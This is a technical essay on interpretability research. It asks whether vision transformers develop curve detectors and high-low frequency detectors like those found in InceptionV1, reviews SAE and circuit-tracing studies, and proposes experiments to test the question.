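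The curve detectors in two earlier layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, have a different flaw. They respond most strongly to a curve at one orientation, but also weakly to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. These weaker responses, which the researchers called echoes, disappear by mixed3b.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton returned to the gaps. The SAE for mixed3b, trained only on the 5×5 branch, had eight times as many features as that branch has neurons. Gorton tested these features on the kind of drawn curves used in 2020. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded at orientations inside the gaps. The SAE also split a double curve detector, 3b:359, into three main features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with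 a stronger sparsity penalty. The double feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

Gorton described this as a very early report and offered examples, not a systematic survey. The finding still affects how to judge a ViT, because a family of curve detectors can have fewer gaps among SAE features than among neurons. A complete circle of SAE features in a ViT therefore doesn't mean that the ViT covers orientation better than InceptionV1 does.

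*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the neurons and the SAE features both divide a single continuous representation. Its method resembles an SAE, but each dictionary entry is a block of several directions, so one entry can represent a property that varies in more than one dimension. In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues then rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees and split the block's output into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once per turn, twice per turn and so on. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

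The first harmonic distinguishes an arch from an upside-down arch. The second can't, because it repeats every 180 degrees. This offers a simple explanation for echoes. Suppose that a unit's response to a curve at orientation $\theta$, leaving out a constant, is

$$r(\theta) = \cos\theta + b\cos 2\theta.$$

The response has a second, smaller peak at 180 degrees whenever $b$ is greater than ¼, so a unit with a strong second harmonic will have this echo. Because a pure line detector has no first harmonic, its echo is as high as its main peak.

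The ten neurons are still real units, but if Fel and colleagues are right, the number of curve detectors matters less than the shape of the representation, and it would be better to compare two networks by their harmonics. Nobody appears to have measured the harmonics for curves in a ViT. Fel and colleagues did study a ViT, DINOv3, but they mostly used its final layer and looked for other properties, such as lighting and shadow.

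### The retest in a supervised ViT

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* contains the closest thing to a direct retest. While annotating SAE features by hand, the researchers found some that seemed to respond to curves. They then generated images with a curve in every patch, varying the angle and curvature. For each feature, they plotted the highest activation across all patches in all images with curves at a given angle against that angle, which gave a radial tuning curve.

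Each feature responded consistently at one angle, and together the features spanned the full circle. They all came from the second layer, as the family criterion requires. (The study numbers layers from zero and labels one of its curve detectors L2#579, so "second" may mean the third of twelve.)

This is good evidence that a ViT can have features tuned to the orientation of a curve. The researchers noticed the features by looking at what activated them in photographs and then tested them on drawings, so the tuning is unlikely to be a by-product of how they chose the features.

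Each point on the tuning curve is the maximum activation across all curvatures and patches at that angle. A low value is strong evidence of selectivity, because it means that no curve at that angle excited the feature much, but a high value only means that at least one curve did. If the researchers drew ten curvatures, for example, each point would be the highest of 1,960 activations. A feature that responded to one curvature in one corner of the image could have the same tuning curve as a feature that responded to all of them everywhere. Position embeddings make this a realistic concern, and plotting the average as well as the maximum would address it.

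Putting a curve in every patch also creates a regular texture. Attention combines information across patches, so a feature could be responding partly to the repetition. Testing with a single curve on a plain background would rule this out.

The study tests much less than the original article did:

| Property | Neurons in mixed3b | SAE features in the supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Ten neurons span the circle, with some gaps | Features in one layer span the circle |
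| Size of curve | Radius of around 60 pixels, with a wide tolerance | Small enough to fit in a 16-pixel patch |
| Straight lines and corners | Weaker responses than to curves | No reported test |
| Color and fill | Little effect | No reported test |
| Photographs | Over 800 hand-labelled images from all activation levels, for one neuron | Annotation based on the most strongly activating examples |
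| Purity | Curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of one neuron's activation | No equivalent figure |

The most serious gap is the missing comparison with straight lines. Some of the features could be line detectors, which also prefer particular angles, unless the plots show a clear difference between each curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The lack of a purity test also matters because, although the annotators could label features with several meanings as "polysemantic", they were working from the strongest activations.

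The tuning curves also cover only one of the study's three models, the supervised ViT-B/16, which the study calls "ViT". The researchers annotated features in CLIP and DINOv2 as well and found a similar mix of categories at each depth, but none of the categories is specific to curves. The study therefore supports the claim that curve-tuned features can form in a ViT trained on labels, but it doesn't establish that they form under other training objectives.

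### How patch size affects the test

The curves in the ViT test also differ greatly in size from those that Olah and colleagues describe. When an arc of radius $R$ crosses a patch of width $P$, it bends away from a straight line by approximately

$$s \approx \frac{P^2}{8R}.$$

Across a 16-pixel patch, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels has an $s$ of only half a pixel, and the radius has to be about 17 pixels or less for $s$ to reach two pixels. Any visibly curved line in the ViT test was therefore much tighter than the curves mixed3b is known for.

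The ViT features may have more in common with some neurons in conv2d2, an earlier layer of InceptionV1, than with the ten neurons in mixed3b. These conv2d2 neurons detect sets of small concentric curves. Based on the network's layer sizes, their receptive fields are 19 pixels wide, only slightly wider than a ViT patch. One way to check the resemblance is to test whether the ViT features have echoes, which the curve detectors in conv2d2 have and those in mixed3b don't.

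Larger patches should make large curves easier to detect. In a 32-pixel patch, an arc with a 60-pixel radius bends by about two pixels, four times as much as in a 16-pixel patch. CLIP allows a direct comparison because its ViT-B comes in both patch sizes, trained on the same image-text pairs. If ViTs detect large curves by combining pieces from several patches, the B/32 model may be able to do so in an earlier layer than the B/16 model. Finding the detectors at the same depth in both would suggest that small patches are less of an obstacle than the geometry implies.

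### Evidence from curves that cross patches

ViTs have attention heads that are sensitive to whether pieces of a curve join up. Tartaglini and Lepori (*I Walk the Line*, 2026) tested seven ViTs, including supervised models, two versions of CLIP, and DINOv2. They drew filled blobs with smooth outlines, then gradually moved one patch of the outline into and out of alignment with its neighbours. For each head, they measured how much attention the neighbouring patches gave to the moving patch. They divided this by the attention the patch received when rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which kept its pixels the same but broke the outline.

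A ratio above one means a head attends more when the pieces form a continuous line. Tartaglini and Lepori found heads with high ratios in every model, mostly in the first four layers. In the best heads, the ratio peaked when the patch was aligned and fell as it moved away. Heads that scored highly on blobs also tended to score highly on open curves and on objects in ImageNet photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets. Two untrained ViTs had ratios of one in every layer except the first, so training seems to cause most of the effect.

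Tartaglini and Lepori also trained probes to judge whether two patches belonged to the same curve in images with two identical curves. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the best probe was right 89.9% of the time on intact curves and 80.5% on curves whose patches they had shuffled or rotated. The figures were 97.3% and 80.7% for DINOv2, and 89.4% and 77.7% for the supervised ViT-B/16. Disabling the five heads with the highest ratios often hurt the probes more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones, although they call these results somewhat preliminary.

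A head that tracks continuity isn't a curve detector, because a straight line is continuous too. None of these experiments required a head to distinguish an arch from an upside-down arch. The experiments do make it more plausible that a ViT could detect a 60-pixel curve, since it has a way to link the curve's pieces. In the supervised models, the heads were concentrated in layers 1 and 2, roughly where the residual replacement study found curve features.

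Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested a wider range of ViTs with striped patterns called gratings, at 36 orientations and five stripe widths. Orientation-selective units appeared in models trained on labels, on captions and on images alone. The training method affected how these units were distributed across layers more than model size did. Gratings can't identify curve detectors because they look the same after half a turn. However, the study's statistics are more careful than those in the existing curve tests. Mohan and colleagues shuffled the orientation labels many times and counted a unit as selective if at most 5% of the shuffled versions scored as well as the real data. Because they picked each unit's best stripe width, they repeated that choice in every shuffle to keep the comparison fair.

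Shuffling isn't enough. Similar orientations produce similar images, so even a random network will often have smooth tuning curves, which easily pass a comparison with shuffled ones. Mohan and colleagues also compared the MLP neurons of a large CLIP-type ViT with those of an untrained copy. Training increased selectivity in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. Orientation-selective neurons in a deep layer would therefore be poor evidence that the model had learned to detect orientation there.

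### A stimulus set for a 16-pixel grid

No published experiment seems to test ViT units for a preferred orientation using curves as large as those in the original work. The following set would do so for ViT-B/16.

Each image is 224 pixels wide and contains one arc on a plain background, a quarter of a circle drawn as a line two pixels thick. The arcs have a radius of 8, 30 or 60 pixels. The smallest fits inside a patch. The largest has ends 85 pixels apart, so it crosses several patches but still fits within the receptive field of a mixed3b neuron. The arcs turn through the full circle in 36 steps of 10 degrees. Each appears at 16 offsets from the patch grid, four pixels apart in each direction, and in nine parts of the image. There are four color schemes, including dark on light and light on dark. That makes

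$$3 \times 36 \times 16 \times 9 \times 4 = 62{,}208$$

images, which a modern graphics processor can run through a ViT of this size in minutes. The researcher would use half of the offsets and color schemes to find candidates and the rest to test them.

Straight lines and right-angled corners in the same positions and colors serve as controls. A third control tests whether a unit uses more than one patch. It takes an arch of radius 60 whose midpoint is at the center of a patch, and replaces everything outside that patch with the corresponding part of an upside-down arch. The lines still meet at the edges of the patch to within about a pixel. A unit that relies on the central patch alone will respond as it did to the original arch, while the response of a unit that combines patches should be closer to its response to the upside-down arch.

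For each unit, the researcher records the activation at the patch containing the arc's midpoint and averages it over offsets, positions and colors. A ViT might store the result in a neighbouring patch instead, so it is reasonable to choose the patch using the first half of the images and then keep to it. A variant of the selectivity score that Mohan and colleagues use can summarize the tuning:

$$D = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

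Here $r_k$ is the average response at orientation $\theta_k$, after subtracting the unit's lowest response. Their version uses $2\theta_k$ instead of $\theta_k$ because gratings repeat every 180 degrees. A unit that responds at only one orientation has a $D$ of 1, and a perfect line detector has a $D$ of 0. A unit with a narrow peak and a second one half as high 180 degrees away has a $D$ of ⅓.

The ten neurons in mixed3b should go through the same test first. Their values of $D$ and their responses to lines relative to arcs set the standard for a ViT. CLIP's ViT-B/16 can use the same drawings as the supervised model, but the DINOv2 model needs new offsets because it has 14-pixel patches.

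The test would confirm that the ViT has curve detectors like InceptionV1's if units in a single layer match the mixed3b neurons on arcs with a 60-pixel radius and together cover every orientation. These units should respond at every offset and in every color scheme, and their responses to the altered arches should depend on the surrounding patches. Far fewer units should pass in an untrained ViT. The researcher would still need to label several hundred photographs from all activation levels and compare the result with the 55% for 3b:379.

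Units might instead pass with the 8-pixel arcs but fail with the 60-pixel ones, or respond only when a small arc fits inside a patch. The ViT would then have small curve detectors tied to its patch grid. The existing tuning curves can establish at most this. Units that respond to arcs of every size but have a $D$ near zero are line detectors.

Adding short perpendicular lines to some of the arcs would test whether ViT curve detectors show combing, a slightly stronger response to curves with such lines. Combing occurs in the original neurons and in networks trained on Places365. One proposed explanation is that many real curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Another is that combing is a side effect of how convolutional networks build curve detectors. Finding it in ViTs would make the first explanation more likely.

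A negative result would be convincing if the mixed3b neurons passed but no MLP neuron or SAE feature in any layer of the ViT did, across several SAE seeds and sizes. A probe trained to read the orientation of the 60-pixel arcs from the residual stream would then help show whether the ViT lacks this information or only lacks separate units for it.

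## Testing whether the same circuit builds the curve detector

Two networks can respond to curves in the same way but compute that response differently. For example, a unit that fires for a small arch but not for an upside-down one might combine detectors for a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. Another unit could produce the same tuning curve by comparing the pixels with a template of the whole arch, without using any line detectors.

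A ViT could realistically detect curves with a template. The windows of InceptionV1's first convolution are only 7 pixels wide, so the network has to assemble larger shapes from pieces. In a viT, even the first MLP has access to a whole 16-pixel patch, and every curve in the existing ViT test fitted inside one patch. Olah and colleagues call a circuit universal only if its weights match as well as its features.

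### How InceptionV1 builds a curve

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how InceptionV1 computes its ten curve detectors. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, outlines the steps in the Alignment Newsletter. The process starts with Gabor filters, which respond to a stripe or edge at one orientation. These combine into rough line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors. Those two then combine into the full curve detectors.

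Color information enters the circuit through the line detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes color contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from units that detect a color change between the areas above and below the line, and negative weights from units that detect a change from left to right. This is true for all hues, so the line detector is selective for orientation but not for color.

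The step from early curves to full curves shows the structure most clearly. Leaving out the other inputs, the response of a full curve detector with orientation $\theta$ at position $p$ is

$$c_\theta(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\varphi}\sum_{\delta} W_{\theta\varphi}(\delta)\; e_\varphi(p+\delta)\Big).$$

Here $e_\varphi(p+\delta)$ is the response of the early curve detector with orientation $\varphi$ at a displacement $\delta$ from $p$, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. For each pair of orientations, $W_{\theta\varphi}$ is a 5×5 grid of weights. When the orientations match, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore responds to matching pieces of curve at each point along its own curve. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. When they differ slightly, the positive weights are larger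 on the side where the two curves line up better.

The grids also rotate. For four detectors 90 degrees apart, each has positive weights from the early detector with its own orientation and negative weights from the opposite one, and the arc of weights turns with the detector. (The grids are slightly simplified, because they multiply two convolutions together and ignore the ReLU between them.)

The researchers tested this account by building an imitation network, whose weights one of them set without looking at the originals. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The network has around 50,000 parameters, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another, which according to Shah reduces the amount to explain about 50-fold. Its curve detectors respond much like the real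 ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they are less robust to changes in color and texture.

This is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the tuning. It also shows the problem with relying on tuning curves, since the artificial and natural neurons have similar curves but different weights.

### Why a ViT has no grid to read

In a convolution, each entry of the grid specifies both where an earlier feature must be and how much it counts. A ViT separates these two jobs. Suppose that an earlier feature $s$ is active at patch $j$, and that a later feature $t$ reads from patch $i$. Ignoring normalization, the contribution through one attention head is

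$$a_s(j)\; A_{ij}\; \big(e_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_s\big).$$

Here $a_s(j)$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is the direction that feature adds to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction the later feature reads along. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ compute the head's values and write them back to the stream. Training fixes everything inside the brackets, so a researcher can compute it from the weights. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ changes with every image and determines which patches contribute.

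Some heads may attend to the same relative position in almost every image. For those heads, averaging $A_{ij}$ for each displacement and multiplying it by the fixed part would give an approximate grid, the closest ViT equivalent of the InceptionV1 weights. Nobody appears to have tried this for curves.

The MLPs add another complication because their nonlinearity makes the effect of one feature depend on which others are active. Transcoders partly solve this. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. *Circuit Insights* (2025) shows that the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is an input-dependent activation multiplied by a fixed number. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, chose transcoders over SAEs for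 their circuits in CLIP and DINOv2 because links between SAE features usually describe one input or batch of inputs, while a transcoder approximates the computation itself.

However, the fixed number covers only connections within one patch. To include attention, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) multiplies by a matrix that describes how a small change at one point in the network affects another. It calculates this matrix for a single prompt, so any connection between patches still depends on the input.

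### Tracing effects instead of weights

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses estimated effects in place of weights. It treats the network as a graph. Each node is either an SAE feature in the residual stream or the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct, and edges connect nodes in neighbouring layers.

The most direct way to measure an edge would be to reset the earlier feature to a typical value, run the rest of the network again and see what changes. Doing this for every pair of features would take far too long, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients:

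$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u - u').$$

Here $u$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $u'$ is its median across the dataset. The first factor is the change in the final quantity $m$ per unit change in the later feature $d$, and the middle factor is the change in $d$ per unit change in $u$. For example, if $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to $m$, then the edge has an importance of 3. For a class prediction, $m$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its average score across classes.

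In principle, each edge has a separate value for every ordered pair of tokens, which means 38,809 values per edge for an image with 197 tokens. The researchers averaged each feature over tokens and calculated only the total for each edge. This made the method about 200 times faster, so it took a few seconds per image.

They also corrected the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs, by extending a method called LibraGrad. It removes or rescales some paths through attention and normalization so that the estimated contributions and a bias term add up exactly to the output. The researchers left out the bias term, which reflects interactions between features. Leaving it out could matter for curves, because a curve detector has to respond to a combination of pieces.

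To find a circuit, the method starts in the last layer and selects the $k$ features that most affect $m$. In the layer before, it selects the $k$ features whose edges to the features already chosen have the highest total importance, then repeats this step for each earlier layer. To explain a single feature instead of a class prediction, the researchers set $m$ to that feature's activation.

### The circuit for an upper-half curve

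The worked example is L3#801, an SAE feature in the supervised ViT that detects the upper half of a curve. Color contrast features in layer 0 combine to form a line detector, L1#299. Line detectors then form a curve detector, L2#579, and curve and line detectors combine to form L3#801. The researchers call this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1 and match two of the steps, contrast to line and line to curve, with the circuits described in the Distill articles.

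They also give one example from each of the other models, L3#87 in DINOv2 and L3#141 in CLIP. In both, lines at different angles combine to form a curve detector. These examples are useful because the published tuning curves covered only the supervised model.

The sequence is right, but it is fairly easy to match because early ViT layers contain many color and line features, and a circuit for almost any simple shape might pass through them. The method does not always find this sequence, since the study's position circuit has different components. Circuits for corners, stripes and circles would still be a better comparison. If those also run from contrast to lines, the sequence is weak evidence of anything specific to curves.

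The last step, from the curve feature L2#579 to the curve feature L3#801, could also be mostly a copy. A ViT's residual stream can carry a feature from one layer to the next, whereas InceptionV1 has no residual stream and has to compute each layer's features from the layer before. When the researchers checked for this in their circuit for Granny Smith apples, they found that, for every layer, the most similar feature in the next layer was also in the circuit, and that most of the strongest edges connected such pairs.

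A copy could even imitate part of the InceptionV1 weight pattern. Suppose that a ViT has a continuous representation of orientation, like the one that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1, and that it forms a circle that stays the same from one layer to the next. The direct connection between an SAE feature at angle $\varphi$ and one at angle $\theta$ in the next layer is then proportional to

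$$\cos(\theta - \varphi).$$

This is positive for similar orientations and negative for opposite ones, even if neither attention nor the MLP does anything. Excitation by similar curves and inhibition by opposing ones would therefore be weak evidence for a shared circuit. The arc of weights is much stronger evidence, because the residual stream keeps each patch separate, so copying can't create a spatial pattern.

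The ViT circuit doesn't show inhibition, and the method is poorly suited to finding it. When an image contains an upper-half curve, the detector for the opposite curve is probably inactive, so its activation $u$ is close to its median $u'$. Its edge therefore has near-zero importance, even if it could strongly suppress L3#801. In InceptionV1, a researcher can see the negative weights without running the network on an image. In a ViT, the researcher would have to activate the opposite-curve detector artificially and check whether L3#801 weakens. It would be best to measure L3#801's score before the SAE applies TopK, since a feature that TopK has already set to zero can't fall further.

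### What the validation scores cover

The researchers tested their method on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. Their main measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(G)$ is the result with every feature in place, $m(C)$ is the result with only the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with an empty circuit. A circuit that does no better than an empty one scores 0, and one that fully reproduces the model's result scores 1.

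Causality measures whether features in the circuit affect one another. The researchers reset the circuit's features in one layer and recorded the fractional drop in each of the circuit's features in later layers. They then averaged the drops over all layers and features.

| | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of traced circuits | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness of random circuits | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
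| Causality of traced circuits | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality of random circuits | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The scores are well above those of random circuits, which is good evidence that the method finds features the models use. Gradient correction accounts for much of the result. Without it, faithfulness was 74.2% in the supervised ViT and only 52.2% in CLIP.

In all of these scores, though, $m$ is a class prediction, so none of them comes from a curve circuit. A circuit can preserve the prediction "teapot" and still poorly describe how the model computed one early feature. The scores also combine results for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all features, so 94.1% isn't the faithfulness of a diagram with a few nodes per layer.

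Causality is the more relevant measure for a curve circuit, and here the method had no clear advantage over Cross-Layer Attribution, an older method designed for convolutional networks. The researchers reimplemented the older method, and it scored 57.2%, 54.8% and 55.1% for causality on the three models. Its faithfulness scores were much lower than the newer method's, at 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%. The researchers suggest that it does well on causality because it looks for features that directly affect later layers.

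A researcher could easily test the curve circuit directly by keeping only its features in layers 0 to 2, resetting the others to their medians, and presenting curves at every angle. If L3#801 kept most of its response and its preferred orientation, the circuit would explain that feature's tuning well.

### What averaging over patches hides

Averaging over tokens removes the locations of the line features, the property that best identifies the InceptionV1 circuit. An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. An upside-down arch has the same three lines, but the falling line is on the left, the flat line is at the bottom and the rising line is on the right. If the curve is large enough for each line to occupy its own patches, both shapes activate the same line features by the same average amounts. A graph of averaged features therefore can't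 show how a curve detector distinguishes the two shapes.

The researchers acknowledge that some interactions between tokens may be important and leave them to future work. They also say that early ViT layers tend to represent images more patch by patch than convolutional networks do. Ding and colleagues' newer method also averages activations over patches, so it has the same limitation.

The graph also combines the effects of the attention and MLP modules into a single edge from one layer to the next. The edge from L1#299 to L2#579 could mean that attention combined line segments from several patches, or that an MLP detected a bent line inside one patch. Only the first would resemble InceptionV1's arc of weights, which combines evidence from different positions.

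Recovering most of the spatial information would take little compute. Covering every pair of tokens takes much more because a class circuit involves many later features at every patch, but for a curve circuit the researcher can choose one curve feature at one patch as the target. A single backward pass then estimates the effect of every earlier feature at every patch on that target. For each line feature, this gives a 14×14 map, which is a reasonable counterpart to the 5×5 grid, although it describes one image and the researcher would need to average it over many.

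### Circuits made of heads and MLPs

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) includes the modules that the residual replacement model skips. The nodes in its graph are whole attention heads and whole MLPs. An edge is the contribution that one module makes, through the residual stream, to the input of a later one. All the heads in a layer share one input node, which keeps the search manageable by limiting a ViT-B to about 2,000 possible edges.

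The Vi-CD method tests edges by intervention instead of estimating their effects from gradients. For each image, an image generator creates a second version by painting over the object and filling in the background. Vi-CD then replaces the contribution along one edge with that edge's contribution from the altered image. If the score for the correct class barely changes, it removes the edge from the circuit and moves on to the next.

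In a supervised ViT-B, the resulting circuits kept close to perfect accuracy on their target class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or at most about 200. Gradient-based methods needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. When Żukowska and colleagues suppressed the circuits they had found for misleading text pasted onto images, the rate at which the text changed CLIP's answer fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

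These circuits don't show whether vision transformers build curve detectors the way InceptionV1 does, because they explain class predictions, and an edge between two modules doesn't reveal whether it carries lines, colors or something else. But the method would adapt well to curves. The target could be the activation of a curve feature, and the two images could be an arch and an upside-down arch, which can be drawn without an image generator. The feature depends on other patches if the circuit needs edges from attention heads, but if edges from the input and the MLPs are enough, the network detects the curve within one patch. It would be particularly interesting to see whether the circuit includes the heads in layers 1 and 2 that Tartaglini and Lepori found sensitive to continuous outlines.

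Repeated runs would be necessary because the circuit found depends partly on the images used. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for the same class circuit using different images, two circuits shared about 60–80% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. An overlap of 70% between the circuits for two curve orientations would therefore be about as high as we could expect from this method. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their edges with an analysis of individual neurons, and something similar would be needed to identify what the edges in a curve circuit carry.

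### An experiment on spatial arrangement

The most informative experiment would change where the line features are active while keeping their average activation the same. It should use a ViT unit that passes the earlier test with 60-pixel arcs, since those arcs cross several patches.

The researcher presents an arch and finds the line features that the unit depends on. The researcher then swaps the residual-stream activations of the rising-line feature on the left with those of the falling-line feature on the right. Each feature's average activation stays the same, so a graph that averages over patches predicts no change. If the circuit is like InceptionV1's, the unit's activation should drop a lot, because the pieces no longer follow the arch. The same swap in InceptionV1, using the line detectors that feed mixed3b, would show how large a drop to expect.

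Repeating the experiment with the arch turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees would test whether the circuit rotates too. These rotations leave the patch grid unchanged. If the circuit rotates, the maps of estimated effects should turn with the arch, as the weights do in InceptionV1.

If the swap lowers the response and the maps rotate, the ViT uses essentially the same algorithm as InceptionV1, with attention in place of the 5×5 grid. If removing the line features has little effect, both networks have a curve detector but build it with different circuits. The published circuit for L3#801 makes the first outcome more plausible, because line features seem to contribute, but the evidence is also compatible with a curve detector that works entirely within one patch.

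## Testing for high-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. In an image 224 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels have a frequency of 28 cycles per image, and stripes that repeat every 56 pixels have a frequency of 4. Photographs mix many frequencies. A hummingbird's feathers in sharp focus contain many high frequencies, while the blurred leaves behind it contain almost only low ones.

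High-low frequency detectors respond where a region of high-frequency patterns meets a region of low-frequency patterns. Unlike curve detectors, they surprised the researchers who found them. They are therefore a good test of universality, because a ViT that also has them would share a less obvious feature with InceptionV1 than sensitivity to curves.

### The fifteen neurons in mixed3a

The photographs that most excite these neurons often show a detailed object, such as the latticework of a microphone, against a blurred background. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* distinguishes these neurons from boundary detectors because they can fire at a change in frequency that isn't an object's edge.

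The researchers also drew images in which a fine pattern meets a coarse one, then rotated the border and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each of the fifteen neurons responded over a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. Orientation here includes which side has the fine texture, so a neuron that prefers it on the left is different from one that prefers it on the right.

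A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already detect oriented changes in texture, or it could take units with no preferred orientation and arrange them differently in space for each detector. The weights from the earlier layer conv2d2 are more consistent with the second. Most of neuron 110's strong inputs either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The other detectors use the same two groups of inputs in different spatial arrangements.

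To check that the groups were real, the researchers used a version of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. If $W_c(n,\delta)$ is the weight from earlier neuron $n$ at displacement $\delta$ to detector $c$, the approximation is

$$W_c(n,\delta) \approx a_{\text{HF}}(n)\,s_{c,\text{HF}}(\delta) + a_{\text{LF}}(n)\,s_{c,\text{LF}}(\delta).$$

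The nonnegative numbers $a_{\text{HF}}(n)$ and $a_{\text{LF}}(n)$ give each earlier neuron's share in a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. The signed maps $s$ show where each factor excites or inhibits the detector. The two maps are nearly opposite, so the low-frequency factor excites a detector where the high-frequency factor inhibits it. In tests with single-frequency textures, each factor responded mainly to frequency and little to orientation.

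Part of this neatness may come from the architecture. InceptionV1 reduces the output of conv2d2 to a small number of channels before the 3×3 convolution that feeds these neurons, which is already a kind of factorization. However, similar factors also appear in networks without this bottleneck. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mainly to find object boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the strongest overall connections to the detectors, eight help detect some kind of boundary. These neurons tend to respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. For example, mixed3b:345, a vertical boundary detector, receives strong excitation from detectors of both directions, along with edges and color contrasts. The detectors also inhibit some neurons, which helps establish that a region is continuous.

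The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and each network's set covered the full circle of directions. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, they found candidates for only three directions. The evidence for these other networks consists of feature visualizations and factorized weights, without the tuning curves that support the InceptionV1 result. It is decent evidence that convolutional networks often learn the feature, but weaker than the evidence for the original fifteen neurons.

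### The indirect evidence from ViTs

Nobody appears to have published a dedicated test for high-low frequency detectors in a vision transformer, so it is still unknown whether ViTs have them. A few studies offer indirect evidence.

One of the two ingredients seems to be present. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* lists low-frequency textures among the features that ViTs share with convolutional networks. But a unit can respond to smooth texture regardless of what lies next to it, so we can infer little from this about whether the network compares neighbouring textures.

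The closest evidence comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the output tokens of DINOv2-Base. To reduce the instability of ordinary SAEs, the paper required each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. It then trained a linear readout to estimate how far each part of a scene is from the camera and examined the SAE features that contributed most to the readout.

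To find out what these features depended on, Fel, Wang and colleagues altered the images in five ways: local median blurring, blurring the whole image, keeping only high frequencies, softly enhancing edges, and warping the geometry. The features formed three groups according to which alterations changed their activations. One group tracked perspective and another tracked shadows. The third responded to both kinds of blurring, and they describe it as detecting "local frequency transitions", referring to the InceptionV1 work. A blog post on the same research (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these features to bokeh, the soft blur photographers use to separate a subject from its background.

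This makes it plausible that DINOv2 has something like a high-low frequency detector, but the blurring experiments can't establish it. Blurring a whole image removes fine texture everywhere, so a fur detector would also respond less. To show that a feature responds more strongly to transitions, the experiments would need to blur one side of a border at a time. They also didn't measure whether any feature prefers a particular direction. Most features were sensitive to more than one kind of cue, although some were strongly selective.

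These SAE features also come from the end of DINOv2, where a feature could reflect the whole scene, whereas the fifteen neurons are a third of the way through InceptionV1. DINOv2 has extra tokens called registers, which don't belong to any patch, and the blog post describes features on them that track motion blur and depth-of-field effects across an image. A patch feature could pick up such information through attention and respond to a photograph because its background is blurred, without locating the border.

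The same study found that the 50 SAE features most important for dividing a scene into labelled regions all fired along contours. High-low frequency detectors also help InceptionV1 find boundaries. Color and brightness are enough to locate most boundaries in photographs, so it would be worth checking whether any of DINOv2's border features respond when only the texture changes.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

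Several papers suggest that ViTs are relatively poor at using high frequencies, which might make high-low frequency detectors less likely to form. The theoretical argument is that an attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which smooths out differences, so repeated smoothing should remove more and more of the fast variation. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarizes earlier work that describes attention as a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies and keeps low ones. It also raises the possibility that some changes in frequency information across layers come simply from reducing the number of dimensions.

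The argument is weaker for texture than it first appears, because attention smooths changes in activations from one patch to the next. With 16-pixel patches, the fastest such change has a wavelength of 32 pixels. Texture finer than that lies mostly inside individual patches, and the patch matrix encodes it in each token's 768 numbers. If a "fine texture" feature is active in every patch on a bird, the map of that feature is smooth across the bird despite the fine detail in the feathers. Averaging would blur the edge of the feathered region more than it would weaken the texture signal inside it.

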